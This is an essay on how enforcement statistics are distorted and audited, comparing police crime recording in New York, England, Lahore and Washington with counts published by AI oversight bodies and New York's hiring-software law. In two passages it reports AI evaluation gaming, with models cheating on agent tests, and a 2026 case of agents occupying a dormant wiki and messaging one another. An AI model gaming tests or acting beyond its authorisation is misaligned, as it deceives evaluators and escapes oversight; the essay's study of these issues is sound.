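# How AI regulators' own enforcement statistics can be distorted, and which audits guard against it

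## Police performance figures and the numbers AI regulators report

Enforcement statistics are a public authority's published counts of the reports of harm it has received, the tests or inspections it has run, the investigations it has opened and the cases it has closed. Legislators consult these figures when they set budgets, ministers use them to judge the heads of agencies, and journalists use them to tell the public whether a law is working. Authorities that oversee artificial intelligence (AI) are only now starting to produce them. Some of these authorities enforce AI rules, as the European Commission does. Others test AI systems or collect the reports that companies must file about dangerous incidents.

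Police forces have been counting for much longer than AI regulators, and their experience points to a basic difficulty. The official who records a harm often works for the organisation that the count is used to judge. For example, an officer who takes a statement about an attempted break-in decides whether to file a crime report and which offence to put on it. At the end of the month, the officer's commander has to answer for the number of burglaries in the district. If the report describes the event as damage to a door, the burglary figure is lower, although the householder is no safer.

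Gaming here means improving a number without improving what it should measure. Honest error and shortages of staff or skill are not gaming, but they can distort a total in the same way. Two careful counts can also disagree. Washington's police counted 126 homicides in 2025 and the FBI's system counted 116, but the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) treats both as correct because the two systems follow different rules. An odd-looking figure is therefore a reason to examine the records behind it, but it does not by itself prove that anyone cheated.

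### Compstat and the English targets

A performance regime rewards or punishes officials according to numbers about their work. The best-known example in policing is Compstat, which the New York City Police Department began in 1994 under Commissioner William Bratton. Precincts sent in their crime figures every week, analysts mapped them, and precinct commanders came to headquarters to explain them to senior chiefs. A commander who could not explain a rise in robberies, or had no plan to deal with it, risked losing the post.

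The case for doing this was sound. A department that learns of a cluster of robberies months later can do little about it, and a commander whom nobody questions has little reason to try. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General lists the four principles on which New York built the system: accurate and timely intelligence about crime, rapid deployment of resources, effective tactics, and continuing follow-up to hold commanders to account. Other cities copied the system. Washington adopted parts of it from 2002, and its inspector general has since looked into allegations that the police there downgraded crimes.

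Compstat's fourth principle works against its first. Intelligence about crime comes from reports that a commander's own subordinates write and review. The harder chiefs press the commander about the figures, the more the commander gains when a subordinate interprets offence definitions in the commander's favour. Compstat therefore gives the people who produce the figures a motive to distort them, although it doesn't force them to, and chiefs can discourage distortion by asking about suspicious reclassifications as sharply as they ask about robberies.

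In England and Wales the pressure came from central government. From 1998 the Labour government set numerical targets for its departments in Public Service Agreements, and the Home Office passed its share down to police forces. In the 2004 agreement, the government promised to cut crime by 15 per cent by 2007–08 and to raise the number of "offences brought to justice" to 1.25 million a year. It measured progress on cutting crime mainly through a household survey, which police officers could not influence by filling in a form differently. The figure for offences brought to justice came from police and court records and included cautions and on-the-spot penalty notices as well as convictions, with a penalty notice for rowdiness counting as much as a conviction for burglary.

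Theresa May, as Home Secretary, abolished the remaining national police targets in 2010, but numerical goals continued. In 2013, for example, London's mayor asked the Metropolitan Police to cut a group of common neighbourhood crimes by 20 per cent.

Ambulance services were governed in the same way, and they are a useful comparison because the thing measured is so simple. From 2002, regional ambulance trusts in England received "stars" that depended partly on how fast their crews reached patients. Successful trusts won public praise and more autonomy, while the government named those that failed. In *Performance, not theatre*, Schuster, a professor of public management at Oxford, reports that the share of patients reached within the time limit rose, but that some trusts altered response times by hand. They also stationed vehicles near patients they could reach in time, which made others wait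 longer. Schuster concludes that the public got no more value from the service, which is a strong conclusion for a short essay that doesn't estimate how much of the improvement was real. Altering response times is falsification, whereas moving vehicles is a real change in the service, made to meet the time limit.

### Two laws and two kinds of gaming

Social scientists commonly describe this problem with two laws. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it to control something. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more others will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor.

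These are rough generalisations, and they cover several mechanisms that call for different remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates them with a simple model. A regulator has a true goal, G, which it cannot observe directly, so it acts on a metric, M. In the mildest case, M is G plus random noise. The districts with the best figures are then probably better than average, but chance errors also tend to have raised their figures. This happens even when no one cheats, and no choice of metric removes the effect completely.

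Manheim and Garrabrant's account of incentives is closer to the police case. When a regulator rewards an agent according to a metric, the agent adds raising that metric to its existing goal. If the agent can find another cause of the metric that the regulator ignored or assumed was constant, it can change that cause without affecting the outcome the regulator wants. They call this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where officials offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them.

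When crime statistics change, the neglected cause is usually the recording rate, which is the share of reported crimes police record out of those they should. The number of recorded burglaries is roughly the number of burglaries, multiplied by the share that victims report, multiplied by the recording rate. Suppose a city has 10,000 burglaries a year and victims report 60 per cent of them. If the police record nine in ten of those reports, the official figure is 5,400. If they record only eight in ten, it is 4,800, and burglary appears to have fallen by 11 per cent although the number of burglaries has not changed. A commander under pressure can cause this drop without ordering it, by no longer correcting officers who fail to file reports.

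When people in AI policy talk about gaming, however, they usually mean cases where the regulator is the victim of the distortion. A company can, for instance, train a model on questions that resemble a regulator's test until the model's score no longer reflects its behaviour elsewhere. The model can also game the test without anyone at the company intending it. The US government's testing centre, described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has a research post on cheating in evaluations of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

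A regulator can distort the figures that others use to judge it. An agency might count a brief re-run of an old test as a new evaluation, or mark a complaint as resolved because the complainant stopped writing. Manheim and Garrabrant's model fits this too, provided the roles are assigned carefully. They give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades, and note that the case differs depending on whether the teacher is the regulator or an agent whom someone else is judging. An AI regulator has both roles, since it examines companies and a legislature or minister examines it.

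Gaming by companies and gaming by regulators need different defences. A regulator can keep its questions secret or write new ones to guard against companies that train for the test. But secrecy doesn't stop a regulator from miscounting its own tests, and may make the miscounting harder to find. The two kinds of gaming can also reinforce each other. A company that fails to report an incident lowers the regulator's incident count without any official doing anything wrong, and an agency that benefits from a low count has little reason to look for unreported incidents.

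### The path from complaint to closure

An agency receives a report of harm, classifies it, acts on it and closes it. Each step involves a judgement and produces a number that the agency can publish.

According to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General, a police officer in Washington writes a field report, a sergeant or lieutenant checks that it is complete and names the right offence, and a watch commander or specialist branch also reviews certain serious crimes. Approved reports then feed the department's public crime website. Detectives may make an arrest, and at some point the department marks the case as closed. Having several people check the report guards against carelessness, but it protects less well against gaming because they all answer to the same chief.

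The equivalent path in AI oversight is newer, and it is easiest to follow in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, the large models that can perform many different tasks. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office has opened a complaint tool for the public, a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers, and a channel for businesses that build products on someone else's model. Providers of the most advanced models must also report serious incidents themselves.

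When a business complains through the third of these channels, it receives a reference number, and the European Commission undertakes to examine the complaint. A harm can first enter a count at this point, but the count depends on which complaints are accepted. The Commission tells users of the public complaint tool that it accepts only complaints about AI systems for which the AI Office has exclusive responsibility, which leaves many others to national authorities. Two clerks could honestly report quite different totals, depending on whether they include the complaints they rejected.

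An official next *classifies* the event. Police choose an offence. An AI regulator may decide whether the event was a "serious incident" at all, whether it broke a rule, and which rule. Downgrading, or recording a serious harm in a less serious category than the facts support, happens at this stage.

*Acted on.* The regulator may then ask questions, test a model, demand changes or impose a fine. These actions differ greatly in severity, and a single total of "enforcement actions" would hide the difference. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, found the requests less simple than their title suggests. Even so, a request for information is much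 less severe than a fine of 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

The last step is closing the case, when someone decides there is nothing more to do. Police forces publish a clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes they count as solved or otherwise closed, and "otherwise closed" can include many outcomes. An AI regulator will need its own rule for when a case has ended, and a company's promise to do better is an obvious reason it might close one early.

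A 2026 case shows how uncertain incident reporting still is. For two months that year, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki, where they wrote roughly 18,000 posts and passed messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that in September a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving an incident report but would not say when OpenAI sent it, although the law requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It was also unclear which category the event belonged in. The EU's code of practice for these models sets a deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, and nobody had shown a theft or any measurable damage. At that stage the Commission had announced no enforcement step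 and was still in contact with the company.

So the harm reached the first step, whether late or on time, but its status at the second was unclear. This isn't evidence of gaming by the AI Office, since a spokesperson may have good legal reasons not to comment on an open matter. But a statistician adding the wiki incident to a table of 2026 cases could not fill in most of the columns with confidence.

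### What the oversight bodies publish

There is little published data on AI oversight compared with a police force's monthly crime tables, and it consists mostly of counts of staff or tests.

The AI Office belongs to the first group. The European Commission's *European AI Office* gives a staff of more than 125. Agence Europe, a news agency in Brussels, put the figure at 140, with 40 of them working on AI safety. The Commission's announcement about the start of enforcement mentions that more than 180 organisations had signed a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content, but that figure describes what the organisations did. Neither Commission document gives a number of complaints received, investigations opened or cases closed. This is not surprising, since the powers over general-purpose models were only about three weeks old when the Office sent its first requests. The Commission's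 *Annual activity report 2025* (2026), from the department that houses the Office, covers a year in which those powers did not yet exist.

Earlier reporting from Brussels does suggest a habit of counting activity, though. The European Commission (2025) described its progress on the AI Act between January and July 2025 chiefly by listing completed steps, such as adopting guidelines, publishing a code and holding roundtables with member states. It also gave national governments a template for their compulsory reports on the resources of their AI authorities. This is normal for a law in its first months, but documents and staff are also the easiest things for an administration to count, and counting them does not measure whether anyone is safer.

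Oversight of the AI Office's work is advisory. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Office briefed a separate Advisory Forum on its enforcement activities on 16 November, though hearing a briefing is not the same as checking the files. Uuk also reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had. The question is sensible, but it means the regulator's count will start from the companies' own. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. However, a regulator that depends on such disclosures cannot tell from them how many incidents went unreported.

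The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart evaluate advanced models, largely by agreement with the companies that make them, and publish counts of their tests. Neither is a regulator in the usual sense. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a total of over 30 models tested since November 2023. It adds that the institute had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* is the institute's first public analysis of trends in those results.

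The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced on 5 May 2026, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The center has since become CAISSI. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that the federal government now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

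The states are further behind in publishing figures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which must also accept reports from the public. Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to the reporting portal but doesn't give the number of reports received. The National Law Review notes that Cal OES will begin publishing anonymised annual summaries of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, and that the state's attorney general will do the same for whistleblower disclosures. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its new office within the Department of Financial Services has no incident reports to count yet.

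| Oversight body | Figure about its own work | Target attached | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, European Commission | More than 125 staff (European Commission); no complaint, investigation or closure counts in its enforcement announcement | None given | No one named |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 30 models evaluated since November 2023 (UK AISI) | None given beside the figure | No one named beside the figure |
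| US CAISI, now CAISSI | More than 40 evaluations completed by 5 May 2026 (NIST) | None given | No one named |
| California Office of Emergency Services | None on its reporting page (Cal OES); first annual summary due by 1 January 2027 | None given | No one named |
| New York, Department of Financial Services | None; reporting duties start on 1 January 2027 | No figure yet | No figure yet |

The British and American totals count different things. AISI counts models, so a second round of tests on the same model adds nothing to its total. CAISI counts evaluations, but its announcement does not define the term, so five tests of one model might add five to its total or only one. Both countries' figures could also include the same joint exercise, such as the one reported in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the two bodies published in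 July.

Outsiders cannot settle such questions by counting for themselves, so they have to take the reported number on trust. NIST's recent list of the American centre's publications includes only a handful of model evaluations, although the centre had completed more than 40 by May. There are good reasons for the gap, since some of the models were unreleased and the agreements with companies allow for classified testing. These documents contain no evidence that either body has inflated its total.

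AI agencies may face pressure over these figures even though none of the figures has a published target. Commanders at Compstat meetings felt pressure through the questions they were asked and the effect on their careers, and an agency head who defends a budget before a legislature may feel something similar. The direction of the pressure is less certain. Police chiefs generally want recorded crime to fall. A testing institute presumably wants its count of tests to rise, much as a police force that counts arrests wants more of them. An incident office could want more reports or fewer, because a low count suggests a safe industry and a high count suggests a vigilant office. These are inferences from how other public bodies behave, and the AI bodies are too new to have confirmed or refuted them.

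Schuster advises against making the people under evaluation the only source of the data in such situations. California's first summary will provide early evidence of how hard this advice is to follow. The state will anonymise the incidents, so someone who has read about one in the newspapers may be unable to tell whether the total includes it.

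## Harms that never enter the count

A regulator can only classify, investigate and close the complaints it has. If an officer turns a victim away, a hotline sends a caller to the wrong department, or nobody looks for breaches that victims can't see, the harm is missing from every later figure, and auditors have no file to reopen. An official who sees only the total may mistake unrecorded harm for good compliance, because both result in a low number.

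The clearest measurement of this problem comes from Lahore, Pakistan, where researchers could compare the crimes people reported with those the police registered. The best-documented AI case is in New York City, where state auditors tested how the city enforces a law on hiring software.

### Unregistered crime in Lahore

*The unintended consequences of accountability* (Ahmed, Latif and Vyborny, 2021) studies Lahore district, which has about 11 million people and 83 police stations. A crime there enters the official statistics when the station files a First Information Report. Police need this document to make an arrest or take a case to court. The law requires them to file one for every report of a serious crime, but in practice the head of the station decides whether to file it. Senior officers and provincial politicians follow the number of registered crimes in each area and question police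 chiefs about it at regular meetings, so a station that registers fewer crimes looks more successful.

Researchers usually have to infer how many reports the police ignored, but Lahore had a second set of records. From 2017, the police introduced an electronic complaints database, station by station, and had civilian front-desk receptionists fill it in. The receptionists are outside the police hierarchy, so the transfers and promotions that senior officials use to reward officers do not affect them. When someone reports a mugging, the receptionist records it before an officer makes inquiries and the station head decides whether to register a crime. The researchers obtained about 690,000 entries from this database, roughly half of them about lost property, and the records of 135,000 registered crimes.

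The police had not registered 74 per cent of the violent crimes in the database or 67 per cent of the non-violent ones. Even for murder and attempted murder, about a quarter of reports went unregistered. Some reports were presumably false or mistaken, so these percentages do not measure gaming alone. But people in Lahore had complained about the problem before the database existed. In a 2016 household survey that Ahmed and colleagues cite, only 7 per cent of people who had reported a crime got it registered, and 60 per cent of the others blamed police unwillingness. In India, researchers sent decoys to police stations to report invented crimes, and the police registered only 48 per cent of them.

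The researchers then asked whether political pressure makes police register even fewer crimes. An election in 2018 brought a new party to power in the province. Politicians from the governing party can influence officers' postings and transfers, so the researchers assumed that police face more pressure where that party has more votes. They compared each station's registrations before and after the election and found that registrations fell most where the governing party's share of the vote had risen. For a rise of 16 percentage points, the average size of the change, a station registered about 6 per cent fewer crimes. That estimate is only just statistically significant, although the same analysis on a different scale gives a clearer result.

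The receptionists' entries suggest that registered crime did not fall just because police under pressure prevented more crime, as the politicians wanted. If police had only prevented some thefts, fewer people would have come to the front desk, but those who came would have been as likely as before to get a report registered. Their chance fell by 2.2 percentage points, or about 7 per cent of its average level. Police did not respond any faster, and the stations had no more officers. Reports of minor property crime also fell while reports of lost property rose, which suggests that police had relabelled some thefts as losses.

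Votes are only an indirect measure of pressure, and on one of the two scales the researchers used, the number of crime reports at the front desk also fell. Part of the decline in registered crime could therefore be real, or staff may have turned people away before typing anything. However, the chance that a report would be registered fell mainly in cases handled by officers who had won promotion under the government then in power, and it is hard to see how better crime prevention could explain that.

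The database also changed how the police behaved. Previously, a uniformed clerk wrote reports in a paper logbook, and a superior had to visit the station to check them. With the database, the complainant receives a printed receipt with a tracking number, and senior officers can look up any report and the station's response. Once a station had fully adopted the database, it registered about one third more crimes, though registrations had not been rising beforehand. Someone who read only the official statistics would have seen what looked like a crime wave. The effect of political pressure also seemed to shrink by more than half after six months, but that estimate is imprecise.

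The police changed both who records reports and who can see them, so the study cannot show which change mattered more. Either could be useful to an AI regulator. Tracking numbers probably helped in Lahore because officers knew that their superiors could check what happened to each report. The reference number that the EU's AI Office gives to businesses would help less if only the complainant and the case handler could look it up.

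The method used in Lahore, comparing a count with a log that someone else keeps, can also be applied to AI oversight. The size of the Lahore effect should not be carried over, because police there routinely ignored a legal duty to register crimes, and there is no evidence that any AI regulator refuses complaints on that scale.

### Complaints about hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must pay an independent auditor each year for a "bias audit", which compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and racial groups. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can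 seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

In December 2025, State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in that period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026).

The department received two complaints in two years, which could mean that employers were obeying the law or that complaints were not getting through. The Comptroller's staff checked the second explanation by phoning in test complaints to 311, the city's general hotline. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of these calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,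 NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city's system did not log most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, and the instructions for complaining online were unclear.

Misrouting is probably not the main reason for the low total, though. If only a quarter of callers get through, two complaints in two years correspond to about eight attempts, which is still very few for a city of New York's size. This estimate is rough because people can also complain online. Most of the missing complaints were probably never made, because a rejected applicant rarely knows whether a person or a program made the decision. As Schellmann, a critic of the law, put it in Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, "Job-seekers are none the wiser."

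A regulator has to look for harms that victims cannot see. The department examined 32 companies that had published bias audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

The 17 are potential violations, and the Comptroller does not enforce the law, so a formal investigation might not confirm all of them. The auditors may also have read the law more strictly than the department did. But DLA Piper reports that the department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but didn't use it, and didn't consult the city's technology office about possible violations. Those omissions probably explain much of the gap.

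### Why the 32 companies cannot stand for all employers

The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published bias audits, so all of them had already met the law's most visible requirement. The most basic breach of the law is using a hiring tool without ever having paid for a bias audit. No employer in that position could have been on the lists, so the department's review could not show how common this breach is.

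The lists could leave out a very large group. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if they were looking for a job. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year, up to November 2024, and found 116 bias audits, which covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. An industry report they cite found that more than 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, and such software often includes automated features.

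It would be wrong to conclude that nearly all of these employers are breaking the law, because under the department's rules it applies only if the employer relies entirely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need a bias audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered questions from Wright and colleagues said it did not apply to them.

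The researchers call the result "null compliance". An outsider who finds no bias audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the rules. Nobody can calculate the share of employers that complied, because nobody knows how many should have published an audit. In Lahore, the receptionists' database provided the equivalent number, but New York has no such record for hiring tools.

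Published bias audits may also look better than unpublished ones. The law sets no limit on how unevenly a tool may treat different groups, but an employer that publishes a bad result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. Some bias auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In the published audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 comparisons fell below the four-fifths mark, a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the rate for the group selected most often. This is consistent with employers withholding bad results, but does not prove that they do.

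The Comptroller's figure of 17 can't be scaled up to the whole city either, because it comes from the same unusual group of companies. An employer that published nothing has no document in which an auditor could find a flaw. The gap between the one problem the department found and the Comptroller's 17 is good evidence of how carefully the department read the bias audits it had, but little evidence of how many New York employers comply.

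### The department's response

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints from intake to enforcement, and more use of the technology office's expertise. But it refused to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified, though it might look at some.

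The department's argument about resources is reasonable, because it has other laws to enforce and searching for hidden hiring software takes staff and technical skill. Its claim about evidence is much weaker. The department had a complaints route that lost most of the test calls and a review of companies that had already published bias audits. Neither was likely to reveal widespread non-compliance if it existed. Better tracking will help the department count the complaints that arrive, but explaining why others never arrive would take the research it declined to carry out.

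Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely uses it. The Comptroller's staff had reviewed the law and interviewed the department's officials, so their view probably deserves more weight. The two accounts may also concern different kinds of investigation, since anyone can read a company's website, but making an employer open up its hiring system requires legal authority.

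The findings, as reported by the law firm and the consultants, show weak enforcement rather than an intent to mislead. The test calls got lost at a general city hotline before reaching the department, and there is no sign that anyone rewarded officials for a low total. In Lahore, by contrast, registrations fell where political pressure rose. New York's case does not meet the definition of gaming, but that does not make the department's figure of two complaints any more informative.

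In May 2026, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office inside the department, with its own online portal that would give applicants a clearer place to complain. Hoodline reports that the office could recommend enforcement action but not impose penalties. Since the office would belong to the department, a separate record of incoming complaints would still be useful for checking its totals.

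### The city's list of its own AI tools

New York City also relies on self-reporting to learn what AI its agencies use. Local Law 35 requires each agency to report every year the algorithmic tools that help it make decisions that materially affect the public. NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) is the resulting inventory for 2025. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 19 reported a total of 86 tools, up from 55 tools the year before. The other 39 agencies reported none, including the Department of Buildings and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

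The technology office does not check those zeros. Many may be accurate, since small bodies such as the Landmarks Preservation Commission may have nothing to declare. citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024) records a City Council hearing in October 2024 at which Alex Foard, an official from the office, said that agencies certify their own returns and that "we accept that certification". Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked about a Department of Buildings tool for inspecting exterior walls, which the State Comptroller had listed as AI and the city's inventory had left out. Foard could not explain the omission and said the decision belonged to the agency. The tool may well fall outside the law's definition, but as with employers under Local Law 144, the body that has to report also decides whether the rule applies to it.

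Foard also told the hearing that agencies had achieved "100% compliance" in all four years of reporting. In context, this seems to mean that every agency sent in a return, and it cannot mean that anyone had found the returns complete. Older reports had given both the number of tools agencies identified and the number they reported. citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology* (2024) records that when Gutiérrez asked why the first number had disappeared, Foard attributed the change to the city's move from an executive order to the new law. That may be the whole explanation, but readers lost a comparison that could have shown how many identified tools agencies had left out.

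DiNapoli's office followed up in 2026 on an earlier audit of the city's AI governance. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that, as of April, the city had only partially carried out the 2023 recommendations. It had written definitions of AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing the risks of its tools, but it still lacked a complete inventory and a formal process for public concerns about AI systems. The auditors were also concerned that agencies report their own tools and that some risk assessments are voluntary.

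A spokesperson for the technology office replied that the latest inventory contained a record number of tools, but that total doesn't show how many tools remain off the list. It could have risen because agencies bought more AI or because they declared more of what they already had. Registered crime in Lahore also rose when recording improved, but the researchers there could compare it with a separate database.

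The city does plan independent checks. In 2025, the City Council passed a law creating an office to audit agencies' AI tools and investigate complaints from the public, according to New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office* (2025). The office was due by June 2026. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported in July that the city had budgeted $1.4 million for six employees, but that there was no sign the office existed yet. City Hall said that month that work was moving ahead, and had announced nothing more by late August.

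## Serious harms recorded as minor ones

A harm can be recorded and still be missing from the published figures. The Metropolitan Police Department in Washington, D.C., publishes a daily crime report that covers only nine kinds of felony. If an officer files an event under any other offence, the victim still has a case number, but the event does not appear in the daily figures. Downgrading an offence is harder to notice than refusing to take a report, because the victim rarely learns which offence the police chose and so has no reason to complain.

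### How a report is downgraded

Suppose a resident comes home to find the door open and the television gone. In House Oversight Committee Majority Staff's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), an anonymous Washington district commander described finding a report like this classified as "unlawful entry" and "theft" when it read like a burglary. Burglary means entering a building in order to commit a crime there, so an officer who records the entry and the theft separately drops the connection between them. The commander conceded that both labels were technically correct. The theft may still appear in the daily report, but unlawful entry is not one of the nine offences, so the burglary figure falls.

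Another commander told the same investigators about a shooting in which nobody was hit. The commander reported it up the chain as an assault with a dangerous weapon, an offence the department publishes. The patrol chief called a more senior chief, then called back and suggested that it sounded like "endangerment with a firearm", a newer offence that covers firing a gun recklessly and that the department does not publish. The commander asked whether this was a question or an order, and was told that the senior chief had decided. The new label leaves out any attack on a person, so it would be right if the gunman was firing into the air but wrong if he was shooting at someone.

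Thefts are even easier to downgrade. Washington's law has a lesser offence called "taking property without right", which does not require proof that the taker meant to deprive the owner of it. If an officer leaves out the intent, the theft becomes an offence outside the nine that are published. Depositions quoted by the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, describe a plan to do this in one police district in 2018 and 2019. A police official acknowledged that the district chose the label because the daily report did not track it, and in March 2019 a captain emailed officers asking them to reclassify minor thefts.

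A supervisor can also change a report after the officer has finished it. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General found that authorised users of the department's records system could edit an approved report, including the offence and the case notes, without a second approval. The system did not notify the officer who wrote the report or that officer's supervisor. It logged edits, but no unit routinely read the log. Officers could also submit reports with a blank narrative, which left reviewers with nothing to check the offence against. Of 107 reports that supervisors had sent back between 2021 and 2025, 66 lacked an adequate narrative or other required information. These were all rejected reports, so they do not show how common the problem was across all reports.

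Many offences are reclassified for legitimate reasons. A witness may retract a statement, or camera footage may show that a reported robbery was a quarrel over a debt. A count of reclassified reports therefore cannot measure gaming. Someone has to read the narrative in each report and judge whether the new label fits the facts better than the old one.

### Five inquiries in Washington

The Washington dispute became national news in the summer of 2025. The city's police department had suspended a district commander, Michael Pulliam, over changes to crime data, and he denied wrongdoing. President Trump cited the case when he took temporary control of the department in August and sent in the National Guard. Five official inquiries followed, and several of the people running them had a political interest in the findings.

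The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee interviewed eight current and suspended commanders and published its findings on 14 December 2025. Its staff described five crime briefings a week, two in person and three by video, at which Chief Pamela Smith berated commanders whose published figures had risen. One commander called the briefings "an atonement for our sins". Commanders testified that Smith wanted to hear about any crime that would affect the daily report before officers entered it in the system. Several said colleagues had lost their posts after bringing bad news.

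Five days later, House Oversight Committee Democratic Staff's *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) used the same eight interviews to argue the opposite. The Democratic staff quoted commanders who had felt no pressure to choose lesser offences, and one who thought most "endangerment" cases would previously have been recorded as something even less serious. Another said that a commander who hides crime loses officers to other districts, which is an incentive to record accurately. The majority gave this incentive little weight. But both staffs chose their quotations from transcripts that the majority had not released, so outsiders could not judge which selection was fairer. Some commanders' testimony supports both accounts, since a person can feel pressure without being ordered to falsify anything.

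Federal prosecutors had better evidence, because they read the police reports themselves. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges*, U.S. Attorney Jeanine Pirro said her office had reviewed almost 6,000 reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. She concluded that police had misclassified "a significant number" of reports, which made crime look lower than it was, but that this was not a crime. Her statement gave no error rate. Without one, and without knowing how her staff picked the reports, nobody can estimate how far the city's totals were off.

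The Democratic staff put a few numbers from a leaked draft of the prosecutors' findings in a footnote. The reviewers found only six misclassified cases of endangerment with a firearm, none of which should have been recorded as assault with a dangerous weapon. They also found ten aggravated assaults that should have been recorded as assault with a dangerous weapon. These small numbers undercut the majority's best-known example, but they don't cover theft. The draft also complicates the case against Smith. Fox 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'*, which relays the *Washington Post*'s account of the draft, quotes a passage in which witnesses describe deliberate downgrading that went back years. This fits the depositions about 2018 and 2019, long before Smith became chief.

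The police department's own inquiry examined individual conduct in the most detail. Reporters obtained the resulting 554-page document, which the department has not released. The Washington Times (2026) reported that investigators linked 19 officers to misconduct over crime data, and that 13 of them faced dismissal. Pulliam had reclassified 157 offences, and said he did so to make them more accurate. Captain George Donigian had downgraded 360 theft reports to taking property without right, and admitted mislabelling crimes because of "extreme pressure and maltreatment from command staff". A lieutenant told investigators that everyone knew the 7th District was "cooking the books".

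Donigian's admission is the strongest evidence of gaming in the affair because it covers both the mislabelling and the motive. Washington's police recorded roughly 7,000 larcenies in the first half of 2026, or about 1,000 for each of the seven districts. If all 360 of Donigian's reports fell within six months, they would equal about 5 per cent of the city's larcenies but more than a third of an average district's. They may have covered a longer period. One captain could therefore substantially change the figures used to judge a district commander without creating a citywide fall in crime.

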